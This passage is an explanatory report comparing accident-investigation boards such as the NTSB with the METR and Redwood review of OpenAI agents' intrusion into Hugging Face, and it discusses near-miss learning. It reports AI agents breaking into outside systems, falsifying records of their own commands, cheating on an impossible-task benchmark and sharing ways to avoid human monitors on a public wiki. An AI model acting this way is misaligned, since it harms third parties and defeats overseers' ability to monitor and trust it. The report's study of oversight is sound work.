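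The Cyber Safety Review Board had no such protection. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and the Department of Homeland Security set it up in February 2022. Its members were government officials and company security experts who kept their other jobs. Biden directed it to start with the SolarWinds intrusion, in which Russian hackers broke into federal agencies' networks, but the board reviewed a flaw in the widely used Log4j software instead.

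The board could still be critical. In 2024 it concluded that Chinese hackers' intrusion into Microsoft's email service had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. However, the board relied on Microsoft's cooperation, which it could not have compelled. In January 2025 the department dismissed the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies, and they never published a report on those intrusions.

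The Columbia board started with even less independence and gained more. NASA's administrator appointed it within hours of the shuttle's loss in February 2003, under an existing NASA plan. The board was originally supposed to report to him within 60 days, with support from NASA staff. Members of Congress objected that NASA was in effect investigating itself. The board's chairman, retired admiral Harold Gehman, got the charter changed so that the board could set its own schedule and release its report directly to the public. He also recruited members from outside government, hired separate staff, and asked NASA to remove managers who had run the mission from the investigation, which it eventually did.

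These changes helped the board test NASA's assumptions for itself and blame the agency's culture and history as well as the foam that had struck the wing. But its independence depended on a determined chairman and intense public attention, and an investigation of a smaller accident might have neither. The board also disbanded after reporting. A separate task group later found that NASA had not fully met three of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to complete before flying again, but NASA launched anyway in July 2005.

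Whether an accident board controls the scope of its investigation, its staff and the publication of its results seems to matter more for an honest finding than who created it. A legal foundation matters more for the board's survival and for pursuing recommendations over many years. Subpoena power is most valuable when a company has reasons not to cooperate, so the successes of voluntary boards don't show that boards can do without it.

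### Does a board have to wait for an accident?

One objection is that an accident board arrives too late. The close encounters near Washington were on record for years, but NTSB researchers brought the data together only after the collision, even though the board was independent.

The NTSB can investigate events that kill nobody. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 shortly after takeoff, causing only minor injuries. Investigators found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the airplane, and the NTSB issued 19 new recommendations. If the panel had failed at a higher altitude, with people out of their seats, the result could have been much worse. The NTSB can also study risks that extend beyond one accident. But it had 416 employees in September 2025, too few to watch every database for the whole transportation system.

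Investigating one accident can also prevent accidents elsewhere. Since the Washington collision, the FAA has audited helicopter charts nationwide and planned changes around Los Angeles, New York and other cities. But the NTSB noted that the FAA's first national analysis of helicopter routes did not include Reagan National, which was to have a separate review.

Accident boards work best where accidents are frequent enough for investigators to learn from and small enough for the industry to survive. The NTSB deals with more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year, most of them small. Investigators would have to rely much more on near misses in a field where serious accidents are rare or the first could be catastrophic.

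## Who has investigated AI incidents, and on what terms?

No accident board covers AI, so outsiders who investigate AI incidents either accept the developer's terms or rely on public evidence. The most thorough outside investigation so far, by METR and Redwood Research, described in detail what OpenAI's agents did during the Hugging Face intrusion. But OpenAI's terms excluded its own response, which is where any habituation would have shown. Members of Congress and state attorneys general have asked about that response but appear to have published no findings as of early December 2026.

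### The METR and Redwood investigation

METR and OpenAI agreed on an investigation on July 29, 2026, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the intrusion. METR sent two of its staff, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk, and contracted with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. The plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and with 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Most of these entries were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

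OpenAI set the investigation period as June 26 to July 13. Nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later, so the first eleven days, including the June 27 alert and the July 5 security incident, got little attention.

The agreement listed seven questions. Six were about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the other one, whether the ExploitGym benchmark had contributed to the behavior. That question was reasonable, but it was also the most likely to produce an explanation partly outside OpenAI. METR found that the benchmark's many impossible tasks had pushed agents toward cheating.

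Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the agents had compromised its systems, and whether its planned remedies would help. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and had no mandate to check it. There is therefore little independent confirmation of OpenAI's account of the warnings in May, June and early July.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. To address this, METR stated on the first page that the text mentions every important removal. The redactions it mentions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model. OpenAI also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, whereas METR's private version had more than 100. METR sent OpenAI six versions of the report in August and received four rounds of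 comments. In response, it corrected errors and changed the structure, emphasis and tone.

METR took no fee, but it used about $400,000 worth of free API credits. It spent them on the investigation itself, so they are probably a smaller conflict of interest than its need for future access to OpenAI's models.

### What the late data changed

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts. By the end of the first visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They received the full message board only late on the last day. On August 3, METR asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if the report could say what was missing. OpenAI accepted, explaining that assembling the data would take substantial extra time.

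METR then tested how much it was missing. It drew 100 messages at random from the board, found that 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15. It found the writers of only three. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and traced about a quarter of them.

In its August 7 draft, METR warned that the transcripts probably covered a minority of the relevant activity. OpenAI then searched for every agent that had used the board and collected about 1,200 transcripts, some of which METR already had. In a new random sample of 100 messages, METR could trace 99 to a definite or likely author. It estimated that it now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

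According to Jackson and Ford, Greenblatt wrote that the investigators' understanding of what had happened "shifted greatly" during the last visit. Until then, METR had been unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination was. With the fuller data, it could reconstruct large joint projects. It also discovered that some agents had falsified the recorded results of their own commands, which an earlier automated search for deception had missed. And it learned that a word it had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had organized much of the work.

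If the investigators had stopped after the planned two days, their account would have been much less detailed and partly wrong. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting them back. METR probably helped too by insisting on printing what was missing, because if OpenAI hadn't invited them back, it would have faced a published report that called its data incomplete. But this pressure only worked because OpenAI cared how the report would look.

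### Using AI to read the evidence

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. If the average transcript ran to 2 million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours to read each one and about 65 years of full-time work to read them all.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the result a "slop-vestigation." The AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only some of it. They found, for example, that an agent had overlooked a lot of data when preparing a chart. They also ran automated searches for joint projects and team structures among the attackers, but did not have time to read much of the output.

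METR was especially concerned that Sol's analysis was too charitable, because Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another Sol agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the write-up may have made the behavior sound *too* concerning, since other agents had approved the submission. NASA's reviewers had a similar weakness when they relied on analysis from the project groups they were reviewing. METR saw no specific case of Sol lying, but it was not confident that it would have noticed one.

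The attackers might also have altered the evidence. When OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents already had administrator access to the system that held it. METR considers it unlikely that the agents changed or deleted messages, but could not rule it out.

### How the terms compare with an accident board's

| Feature | NTSB | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | The NTSB, under federal law | OpenAI, by invitation |
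| Dates and questions | The NTSB decides | OpenAI chose the dates, and an agreement fixed seven questions |
| Evidence | Subpoenas and control of the wreckage | Data that OpenAI chose to supply, without access to the main model |
| Investigators | Permanent staff, helped by specialists from the parties | Three researchers for six days |
| The organization's own decisions | Included | Excluded |
| Role of the organization | Helps establish facts but takes no part in the analysis | Supplied the facts and commented on drafts of the analysis |
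| Publication | The NTSB decides | METR published after OpenAI had made redactions |
| Funding | Congress | No fee, but about $400,000 in API credits |
| Follow-up | Staff track replies to recommendations | Outside the scope |

METR published four weeks after its first visit, while the NTSB took almost a year to finish its report on the Washington collision.

### The investigation METR wanted

On July 28, the day before it reached the agreement with OpenAI, METR described a much deeper kind of investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them in depth.

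Investigators would have to establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active, and how the agents' reasoning developed. They would ask whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, for example by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behavior, and assess whether the developer's planned remedies would address that cause.

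A full investigation of an AI incident requires extensive access. Investigators would need to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behavior in similar situations. They would need to read complete transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they could also retrain a model without certain data to see whether the behavior disappears. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower investigations could establish basic facts sooner.

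The August investigation was one of these narrower ones. METR got nearly complete transcripts and interviews with researchers, but it could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and said that its own researchers could not use it either. Locking up a dangerous model in this way is sensible containment, but it prevents anyone from finding out what else the model would do. The agreement also excluded the questions of how the behavior had arisen in training and whether it belonged to a broader pattern.

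Even the full version might miss habituation, because METR designed it mainly to explain why a model misbehaves. The questions The Decoder lists do not include why staff let an evaluation continue after an alert. An accident board would treat that decision as part of the accident, as the NTSB did with the FAA's failure to act on years of close calls.

### Was it independent?

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI with bringing in respected outsiders, but they argue that a company with so much at stake should not choose its own investigators. In *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, Nolan (2026) reports that the AI policy researcher Peter Wildeford considered a genuinely independent investigation impossible on OpenAI's terms. Wildeford compared the situation to a plane crash inquiry in which someone has already destroyed the wreckage and investigators have only days to read thousands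 of pages of logs. The wreckage comparison may be too strong, because OpenAI says it encrypted the main model, not that it deleted it. Someone with legal powers might still be able to examine the model.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that the problem is structural, because groups like METR need access to the companies' models and so have to weigh how hard they can press. METR partly concedes this in a footnote, which says that it depends on strong working relationships with companies and worried about discouraging them from inviting investigators in the future. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, although METR stands by its conclusions.

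One commenter on the published report argued that METR should have protested publicly or withdrawn once it knew that agents had begun coordinating before the period it was allowed to study. Another praised the investigators' work but objected to calling it independent when OpenAI could redact the report and refuse access next time.

METR replies that early access is very valuable and companies should not regret granting it. OpenAI shared unredacted transcripts, answered questions during a busy period, and supplied more data when METR asked. If critics treat the first company to do this as though it had hidden something, the next company may not invite anyone. METR therefore calls the investigation an "excellent precedent." But Cotra has written that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to volunteer, so she and the critics largely agree about the long term.

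The reply is a good reason for METR to have taken part, since the alternative was OpenAI's account alone, but a weaker reason to praise the terms. The next developer could offer three researchers six days and dates of its own choosing, and point out that METR had called such an arrangement excellent. A better baseline would be the terms of METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, on agents inside four AI companies. METR said the companies approved the release of non-public evidence but "had no editorial control."

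In September 2026, METR also announced an inquiry into incidents at Anthropic, but it appears to have published no result by early December. Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In a letter released by the Office of Representative Casar, House Democrats complained that Anthropic had failed to detect three such attacks for months. Anthropic examined the four cases itself in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), and judged the behavior misaligned but found no attempt at concealment. Outside confirmation would be useful because METR's early searches at OpenAI missed the falsified records.

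### Investigators nobody invited

The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, could investigate without OpenAI's permission because agents had left evidence on a public website. Nolan reports that the agents spent about two months using DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language programming wiki, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on tests and avoid human monitors. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI.

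The activity stopped abruptly after visits to the site from addresses linked to OpenAI, so the researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone.

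OpenAI described the wiki episode as misalignment similar to cases it had already disclosed, and argued that the industry has no standard for reporting such cases. The comparison may be accurate, but judging events by their resemblance to earlier ones can shift what people consider normal. A company that discloses only what seems new will disclose less as its agents' misbehavior becomes familiar.

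The researchers soon found at least 12 more affected sites, according to Nolan (2026) in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*. Outsiders can use public traces like these to find incidents that a company has not disclosed, but not to learn how its staff discussed the incidents or why it kept quiet.

### Congress and the states

Calls for a congressional investigation began soon after OpenAI's first disclosure. One was Public Citizen's open letter of July 31, *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). In August, 51 House Democrats signed two letters that pressed OpenAI and Anthropic for explanations and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). The letter to OpenAI, which Representative Casar's office released, asked the company to publish its logs of the incident.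 Representative Pat Ryan later said that OpenAI had refused to answer when he and Casar asked whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan and Casar could not issue a subpoena themselves because they belonged to the minority party.

Senator Richard Blumenthal came closer to asking about habituation. In a September 9 letter (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026), he requested a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorization. He also asked whether OpenAI had restricted METR's access and when the board's safety committee had learned of the breaches. He quoted an OpenAI employee who told Time that the intrusion looked from outside like a big warning shot, but that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while."

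That remark is suggestive because it describes an event that alarmed the public but was familiar to staff. But it is one anonymous comment, and the speaker may have been complaining that colleagues were too relaxed or just stating a fact. The list Blumenthal requested by September 24 would be better evidence, but no reply appears to be public.

On September 30, a Senate homeland security subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Senators heard instead from researchers, legal scholars and cybersecurity experts (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). Josh Hawley, who chaired the hearing, argued that developers should be liable for damage, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Such a hearing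 can build support for a law, but these outside experts could not tell senators what OpenAI's responders had known in June.

The day before, the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, had published *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* (Toh, 2026). In it, Toh urged the government to evaluate systemic failures in order to develop meaningful regulation. This is closer to an accident board's approach than asking only who should pay would be.

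State attorneys general can get evidence more directly because they can investigate possible violations of state law and sue. On August 3, fifteen of them wrote to OpenAI that it might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of records and warned of court sanctions if it did not. These include records of what OpenAI knew about the intrusion, earlier cases of unauthorized access, and staff complaints about weak safeguards. Such records might show whether the June 27 responders had become used to that kind of alert.

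The attorneys general also demanded that OpenAI protect whistleblowers, and that it stop testing models on advanced hacking until it could show the tests were under control. The second demand puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, as a good fixed criterion would. But a long halt would remove one of the main ways to find out how dangerous a model is.

Another drawback of investigations aimed at liability is that employees who expect a lawsuit may say as little as possible. Liu reports that Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California on September 29 over the intrusion, seeking an order to keep the company's agents out of other people's systems. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit." Litigation could force OpenAI to hand over documents, but a settlement or dismissal could leave them private.

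### Proposals for an AI incident board

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have called for a new federal agency to investigate AI companies, according to Common Dreams. Congress had not created one by early December 2026. Krueger wants dozens of independent investigators with as much time and access as they need. A commenter on METR's report suggested requiring an outside investigation whenever an incident passes a severity level set in advance, so that the decision would not be up to the developer.

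A government board might be too slow. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra eight days after METR published its findings, and a report that takes a year could describe models nobody uses any more. The NTSB partly solves this problem by issuing urgent recommendations, but an AI board would probably need to publish interim findings routinely.

An AI board would also need to decide what counts as an incident. METR's May report alone documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions, and most companies probably have many more. The NTSB has had decades to learn which events matter. An AI board that chose badly could spend its time on trivial cases or become used to them itself.

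METR's worry about discouraging companies also applies to a compulsory board. A developer could no longer refuse an investigation, but it could monitor its agents less closely and so find fewer incidents to report. The board would have to penalize poor monitoring more heavily than honest reporting.

Secrecy is a harder problem, because transcripts can reveal how a company trains its models and how to carry out working attacks. A board therefore could not just publish its evidence as the NTSB does, and outsiders would have to take more of its conclusions on trust. The people best qualified to analyze the evidence are scarce, and many work for AI companies or depend on access to the companies' models. Jackson and Ford, despite their criticism of OpenAI, warn that government control has many potential pitfalls and that nobody agrees on how outside monitoring should work. The dismissal of the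 Cyber Safety Review Board in 2025 showed that an administration can easily end an investigation if Congress has not protected the investigators.

Most of these objections concern the analysis of models. They are weaker against a board that examines how companies respond to warnings, because interviewing on-call staff and comparing past alerts is ordinary work for accident investigators. A small board with subpoena power could do that itself and hire groups such as METR to study the transcripts. It would also need its own computing budget, which would be modest for a federal agency, judging by METR's $400,000. The board could use a model from a different developer to check the results.

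## Can an organization learn to treat near misses as failures?

An accident board can investigate only events that somebody noticed and recorded. High-reliability organizations try to keep staff alert to such events by treating near misses as failures. People can learn to do this, at least for kinds of near miss they already recognize, but the evidence that it reduces harm is mostly correlational. Among AI developers, Anthropic is the clearest example so far. In July 2026 it searched its records for unreported incidents and published what it found, though it started looking only after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

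### Where the theory came from

In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study what became known as high-reliability organizations. They observed Navy aircraft carriers, federal air traffic control and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California.

During flight operations on a carrier, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem, regardless of rank, and even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Air traffic controllers with little to do would stand behind a busy colleague and watch for conflicts between aircraft. At Diablo Canyon, staff kept revising the written procedures because they assumed these still contained mistakes.

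Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe condensed such findings into five principles in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001). An organization should be preoccupied with failure, reluctant to simplify, sensitive to what is happening on the front line, committed to recovering from errors, and willing to defer to expertise over rank.

Preoccupation with failure is the principle most relevant to habituation. Staff who follow it treat a small lapse as a possible symptom of a problem with the whole system. They also distrust long runs of success, which tempt people to trim safety margins and stop looking for problems. Weick and Sutcliffe want organizations to treat a near miss as a sign that their safeguards almost failed, whereas most organizations take it as proof that the safeguards work.

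The Berkeley researchers chose organizations that already performed well and did not compare them with similar ones that had many accidents, so their studies cannot show that these habits produced the good records. An aircraft carrier also has advantages that many organizations lack, including constant training and commanders who can suspend flying.

### Routines that make people look

Some routines reward people for reporting their own mistakes. Weick and Sutcliffe tell of a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Commanders sent all the airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool. The next day, they commended the sailor at a formal ceremony, which showed everyone on board that they wanted such reports even when the disruption was expensive.

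Other routines examine successes. Navy officers grade every carrier landing, including the safe ones, and post the grades where other pilots can see them. They judge the approach against a fixed standard, so a pilot who makes a poor approach but lands safely still gets a poor grade.

Protected reporting is for people who would otherwise fear punishment. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The FAA then set up a national reporting program, but pilots hesitated to report errors to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA, which had no power over them, took over the program in 1976.

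Under NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot or controller describes what happened, and NASA's analysts remove identifying details before sharing the report. If the reporter broke a rule and files within ten days, the FAA generally waives the penalty, except for crimes, accidents and deliberate violations. The waiver gives people a self-interested reason to report, which is probably more dependable than relying on their courage.

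Near-miss reports help only if somebody acts on them. Records of close calls near Washington, for example, had accumulated for years before the 2025 midair collision there. Most mining companies require near-miss reports, but Demich, Haas and McGuire write in *The use of workers' near-miss reports to improve organizational management* that it is unclear how much the reports influence what companies do. US nuclear regulators go further and estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor core, as Sattison (2004) describes in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*.

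### People judge by the outcome

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University tested whether people see near misses as failures without such routines. In their best-known experiment, participants read about a manager in charge of an uncrewed spacecraft who skipped some checks under time pressure. The manager made the same decisions in all three versions of the story, but the outcomes differed. Some participants read that the mission succeeded. Others read that a design flaw caused a problem, but the spacecraft survived because of where the sun happened to be. A third group read that the same flaw destroyed the mission.

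*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports that participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but differently after the failure. Both students and NASA employees and contractors did this, so working with spacecraft did not protect against it.

Studies have repeatedly found that people judge a decision by its result. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this in 1988, with only 20 participants in their first experiment. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated that experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes changed how people rated the same decision. They compared successes with failures and did not test near misses, but their finding makes Dillon and Tinsley's result easier to believe.

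Dillon and Tinsley also found that people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options afterward. These participants felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. That is close to threshold drift, because their tolerance for risk rose while their assessment of the evidence did not change. If they had lowered their estimate, the riskier choices could have reflected honest learning, since surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is survivable.

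A near miss provides two pieces of evidence that point in opposite directions. Suppose engineers believe that debris hits one launch in ten and destroys one in ten of the vehicles it hits. They weight each belief as if it rested on ten past observations, and update both as results come in.

| | Chance of a hit | Chance that a hit is fatal | Risk per launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1.0% |
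| After 10 launches with 8 hits and no losses | 9/20 | 1/18 | 2.5% |
| After 100 launches with 100 hits and no losses | 101/110 | 1/110 | 0.8% |

After ten launches, the estimated risk has risen by a factor of two and a half, even though every vehicle returned safely. An engineer who counted only losses would have lowered the estimate. A hundred harmless hits eventually justify some reassurance, but only if the next hit will be like the earlier ones.

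### Can messages change this?

Managers can make people more critical of near misses. In three studies, *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) found that messages from the organization led people to examine near misses more closely. *Organizational Correctives for Improving Recognition of Near-Miss Events* analyzed a database of anomaly reports from uncrewed NASA missions and found that staff reported more near misses when the organization emphasized safety and when the project's stakes were higher. Laboratory experiments confirmed that both conditions helped people tell a near miss from a success.

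Wording also matters. After a near miss, people tend to take more risks if they think of it as a disaster that did not happen, and are more likely to take precautions if they think of it as one that almost happened. A manager can easily choose the second description. But people can also get used to safety messages, so a weekly slogan may be less effective than a routine that requires someone to write down what part luck played.

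Messages will also not help much with near misses that have no name. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* summarizes Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley's study of airline data from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from near misses in recognized categories that had caused accidents before, and learned less from the rest. OpenAI had a similar problem in 2026, when it had no incident category for agents that coordinated with one another.

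Even when a category is clear, the counts can be ambiguous. The same study cites a month of surveillance at four airports, where aircraft on the ground sometimes came within three seconds of a possible collision. The rate was about 30 per 100,000 encounters at Memphis and 5 per 100,000 at Kennedy Airport in New York. Memphis may have been more dangerous, or its crews may have been better at moving aircraft close together. Finding out requires investigating individual cases.

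### Foam strikes before Columbia

NASA's requirements for the shuttle did not allow the external fuel tank to shed debris that could damage the vehicle. Foam came off the tank on the first flight, in 1981, and on most later flights for which investigators had usable pictures. Technicians repaired the damaged heat tiles after each landing, and managers came to think of foam loss as a maintenance problem.

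In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off the bipod ramp, a wedge near the point where the tank joined the shuttle, and dented a metal ring at the base of one of the boosters. NASA had classified earlier known foam losses from this area as in-flight anomalies, a formal status that required engineers to resolve them. This time, managers assigned a study instead, which was still unfinished when Columbia launched three months later.

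About 82 seconds after that launch, foam from the same area hit Columbia's left wing at roughly 500 miles per hour. Engineers who saw the film wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but managers did not pursue the request because nobody had shown that it was necessary, even though the engineers needed the pictures to find out whether there was serious damage. According to *Mission out of Control* (2024), a slide presentation on the accident, managers had become convinced "with little corroboration" that a foam strike could not be a concern. They relied heavily on a heat-tile specialist, although the foam had hit the wing's front edge, which was made of reinforced carbon. On February 1, 2003, hot gas entered the wing during reentry and the shuttle broke up, killing its crew of seven. That July, investigators fired a similar piece of foam at a carbon panel and made a hole about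 16 inches across.

Managers had counted more than twenty years of foam strikes as successes, but most of those strikes involved smaller pieces or hit less vulnerable places. The October strike was a near miss, and NASA reacted to it less strongly than to earlier ones, which makes it an unusually clear case of threshold drift. Classifying it as an anomaly might have delayed Columbia's launch, or might have changed nothing, since NASA had placed a formal launch constraint on the O-rings before Challenger and then waived it flight after flight.

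### Do these routines reduce harm?

Some of the best evidence comes from hospitals. Timothy Vogus and Sutcliffe developed a questionnaire on how often nurses do things like discuss mistakes and look for ways to learn from them. In a 2007 study of 1,033 nurses in 78 hospital units, they compared the answers with medication errors reported over the following six months. Units that scored higher reported fewer errors, particularly where nurses trusted their manager or used standard care plans extensively.

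The study does not prove that the habits prevented errors. Units with enough staff or less complicated patients might have both better discussions and fewer mistakes. The researchers also counted reported errors, and the habits should affect reporting. In the 1990s, Amy Edmondson found more recorded medication errors in better-led hospital units, apparently because nurses there felt safe to admit them. Attentive units should likewise report a larger share of their errors, which would work against Vogus and Sutcliffe's result and makes it somewhat more convincing. But a low count could still mean that a confident unit had stopped looking for errors.

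A randomized trial in industry also provides some evidence that managers can change habits. Researchers gave supervisors feedback about what their workers had heard them say about safety. Over the following weeks, independently scored safety audits improved in the groups whose supervisors got feedback and stayed the same in the others. The trial measured behavior and working conditions, not serious accidents, which are usually too rare for such a trial to detect a difference.

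### Three objections

Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them, because their parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and trouble spreads faster than operators can understand it. Studying near misses helps prevent accidents that resemble them, but the next accident may happen in a new way. Adding safeguards can also make the system more complicated. La Porte and Rochlin replied that they were trying to explain why some organizations running such systems have so few accidents, and had never claimed that these organizations could avoid them all. An organization can still benefit from preventing some accidents even if it can't foresee every one.

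Scott Sagan's challenge is harder to answer because it concerns whether organizations learn at all. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he examined the US nuclear arsenal, which looked highly reliable because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion, and found a long list of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and raised a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

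Sagan found that military organizations often hid near misses or described them as proof that safeguards worked, because an honest account would have embarrassed someone. Protected reporting reduces front-line staff's fear of blame but does little about senior officials defending a budget or a reputation. His evidence therefore supports sending reports to someone outside the chain of command, as aviation does with NASA.

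Nancy Leveson and colleagues objected in 2009 that high-reliability theory confuses reliability with safety. A system can cause an accident even when every part works as designed. Their example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, whose software probably mistook the jolt of its legs unfolding for a touchdown and shut off the engines too early. The sensors and software did what their specifications required. Front-line experts may not see such a problem, because each knows only one part. Weick and Sutcliffe could reply that they never meant reliability in this narrow sense, and that reluctance to simplify should lead people to examine connections between parts. But the advice to treat every failure seriously is still incomplete if nothing has visibly failed.

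This applies to AI, where a model can be dangerous because it pursues its assigned task so persistently. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many consequential AI failures look so much like ordinary operation that users accept them as normal before anyone recognizes a hazard.

### Reporting channels at AI developers

AI developers have some internal channels for safety concerns. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has provided for anonymous reports of possible violations of the policy. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in 2024, after news reports that departing employees could lose equity if they criticized the company. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, and has protected certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the state's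 AI law.

These protections are mainly for people who report wrongdoing or grave danger, and a near miss often involves neither. An on-call engineer who let a suspicious test continue and later regretted it would be reporting their own misjudgment. Aviation protects pilots who report such mistakes, but no leading AI developer appears to have published a comparable rule. A reporting channel is also not enough if managers don't act on the reports. Two OpenAI employees say they warned executives about weak monitoring and the executives didn't act.

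### How Anthropic found its own incidents

OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face intrusion on July 21, 2026. On July 23, Anthropic began checking whether its own models had reached the internet during hacking tests, and stopped all such tests, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found three incidents on July 24, notified the organizations it could reach on July 27, and published on July 30, having searched 141,006 test runs.

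The models had broken into real companies' systems, copied data and obtained credentials. In the most elaborate case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. The damage was limited, but it could easily have been worse. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but because of a configuration error, they did.

The earliest of these three incidents dated from April, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that had built the tests, had noticed any of them. Nor had the two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach. Rewards and legal protection for reporters could not have helped, because nobody had anything to report. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test transcripts.

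Anthropic's first search also missed a set of runs, which the company discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR's inquiry. These runs contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

An absence of known incidents is weak evidence of safety when few people are looking for them. In March, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions was very low, but wrote that its confidence depended partly on the model having been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Nobody yet knew that an early version had attacked outside systems in January. That attack happened in a test and not in public use, so it doesn't refute METR's argument, but it does show that a record can look clean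 because an incident has gone unnoticed.

Anthropic's interpretation also changed. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and said that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably," that they were in a simulation. It was somewhat encouraged that an internal research model had stopped its attack after recognizing that the target was real. In September, Anthropic withdrew its first explanation. It judged that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what they had written about their own beliefs.

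Anthropic also tested the encouraging case by restarting the research model from the point where it had stopped and letting it choose again many times. The model stopped in only about 5% of these runs, so Anthropic concluded that the original decision may have been luck. Dillon and Tinsley's participants failed to ask whether luck explained the spacecraft's outcome. AI developers can answer that question much more directly than NASA could, because they can rerun a near miss.

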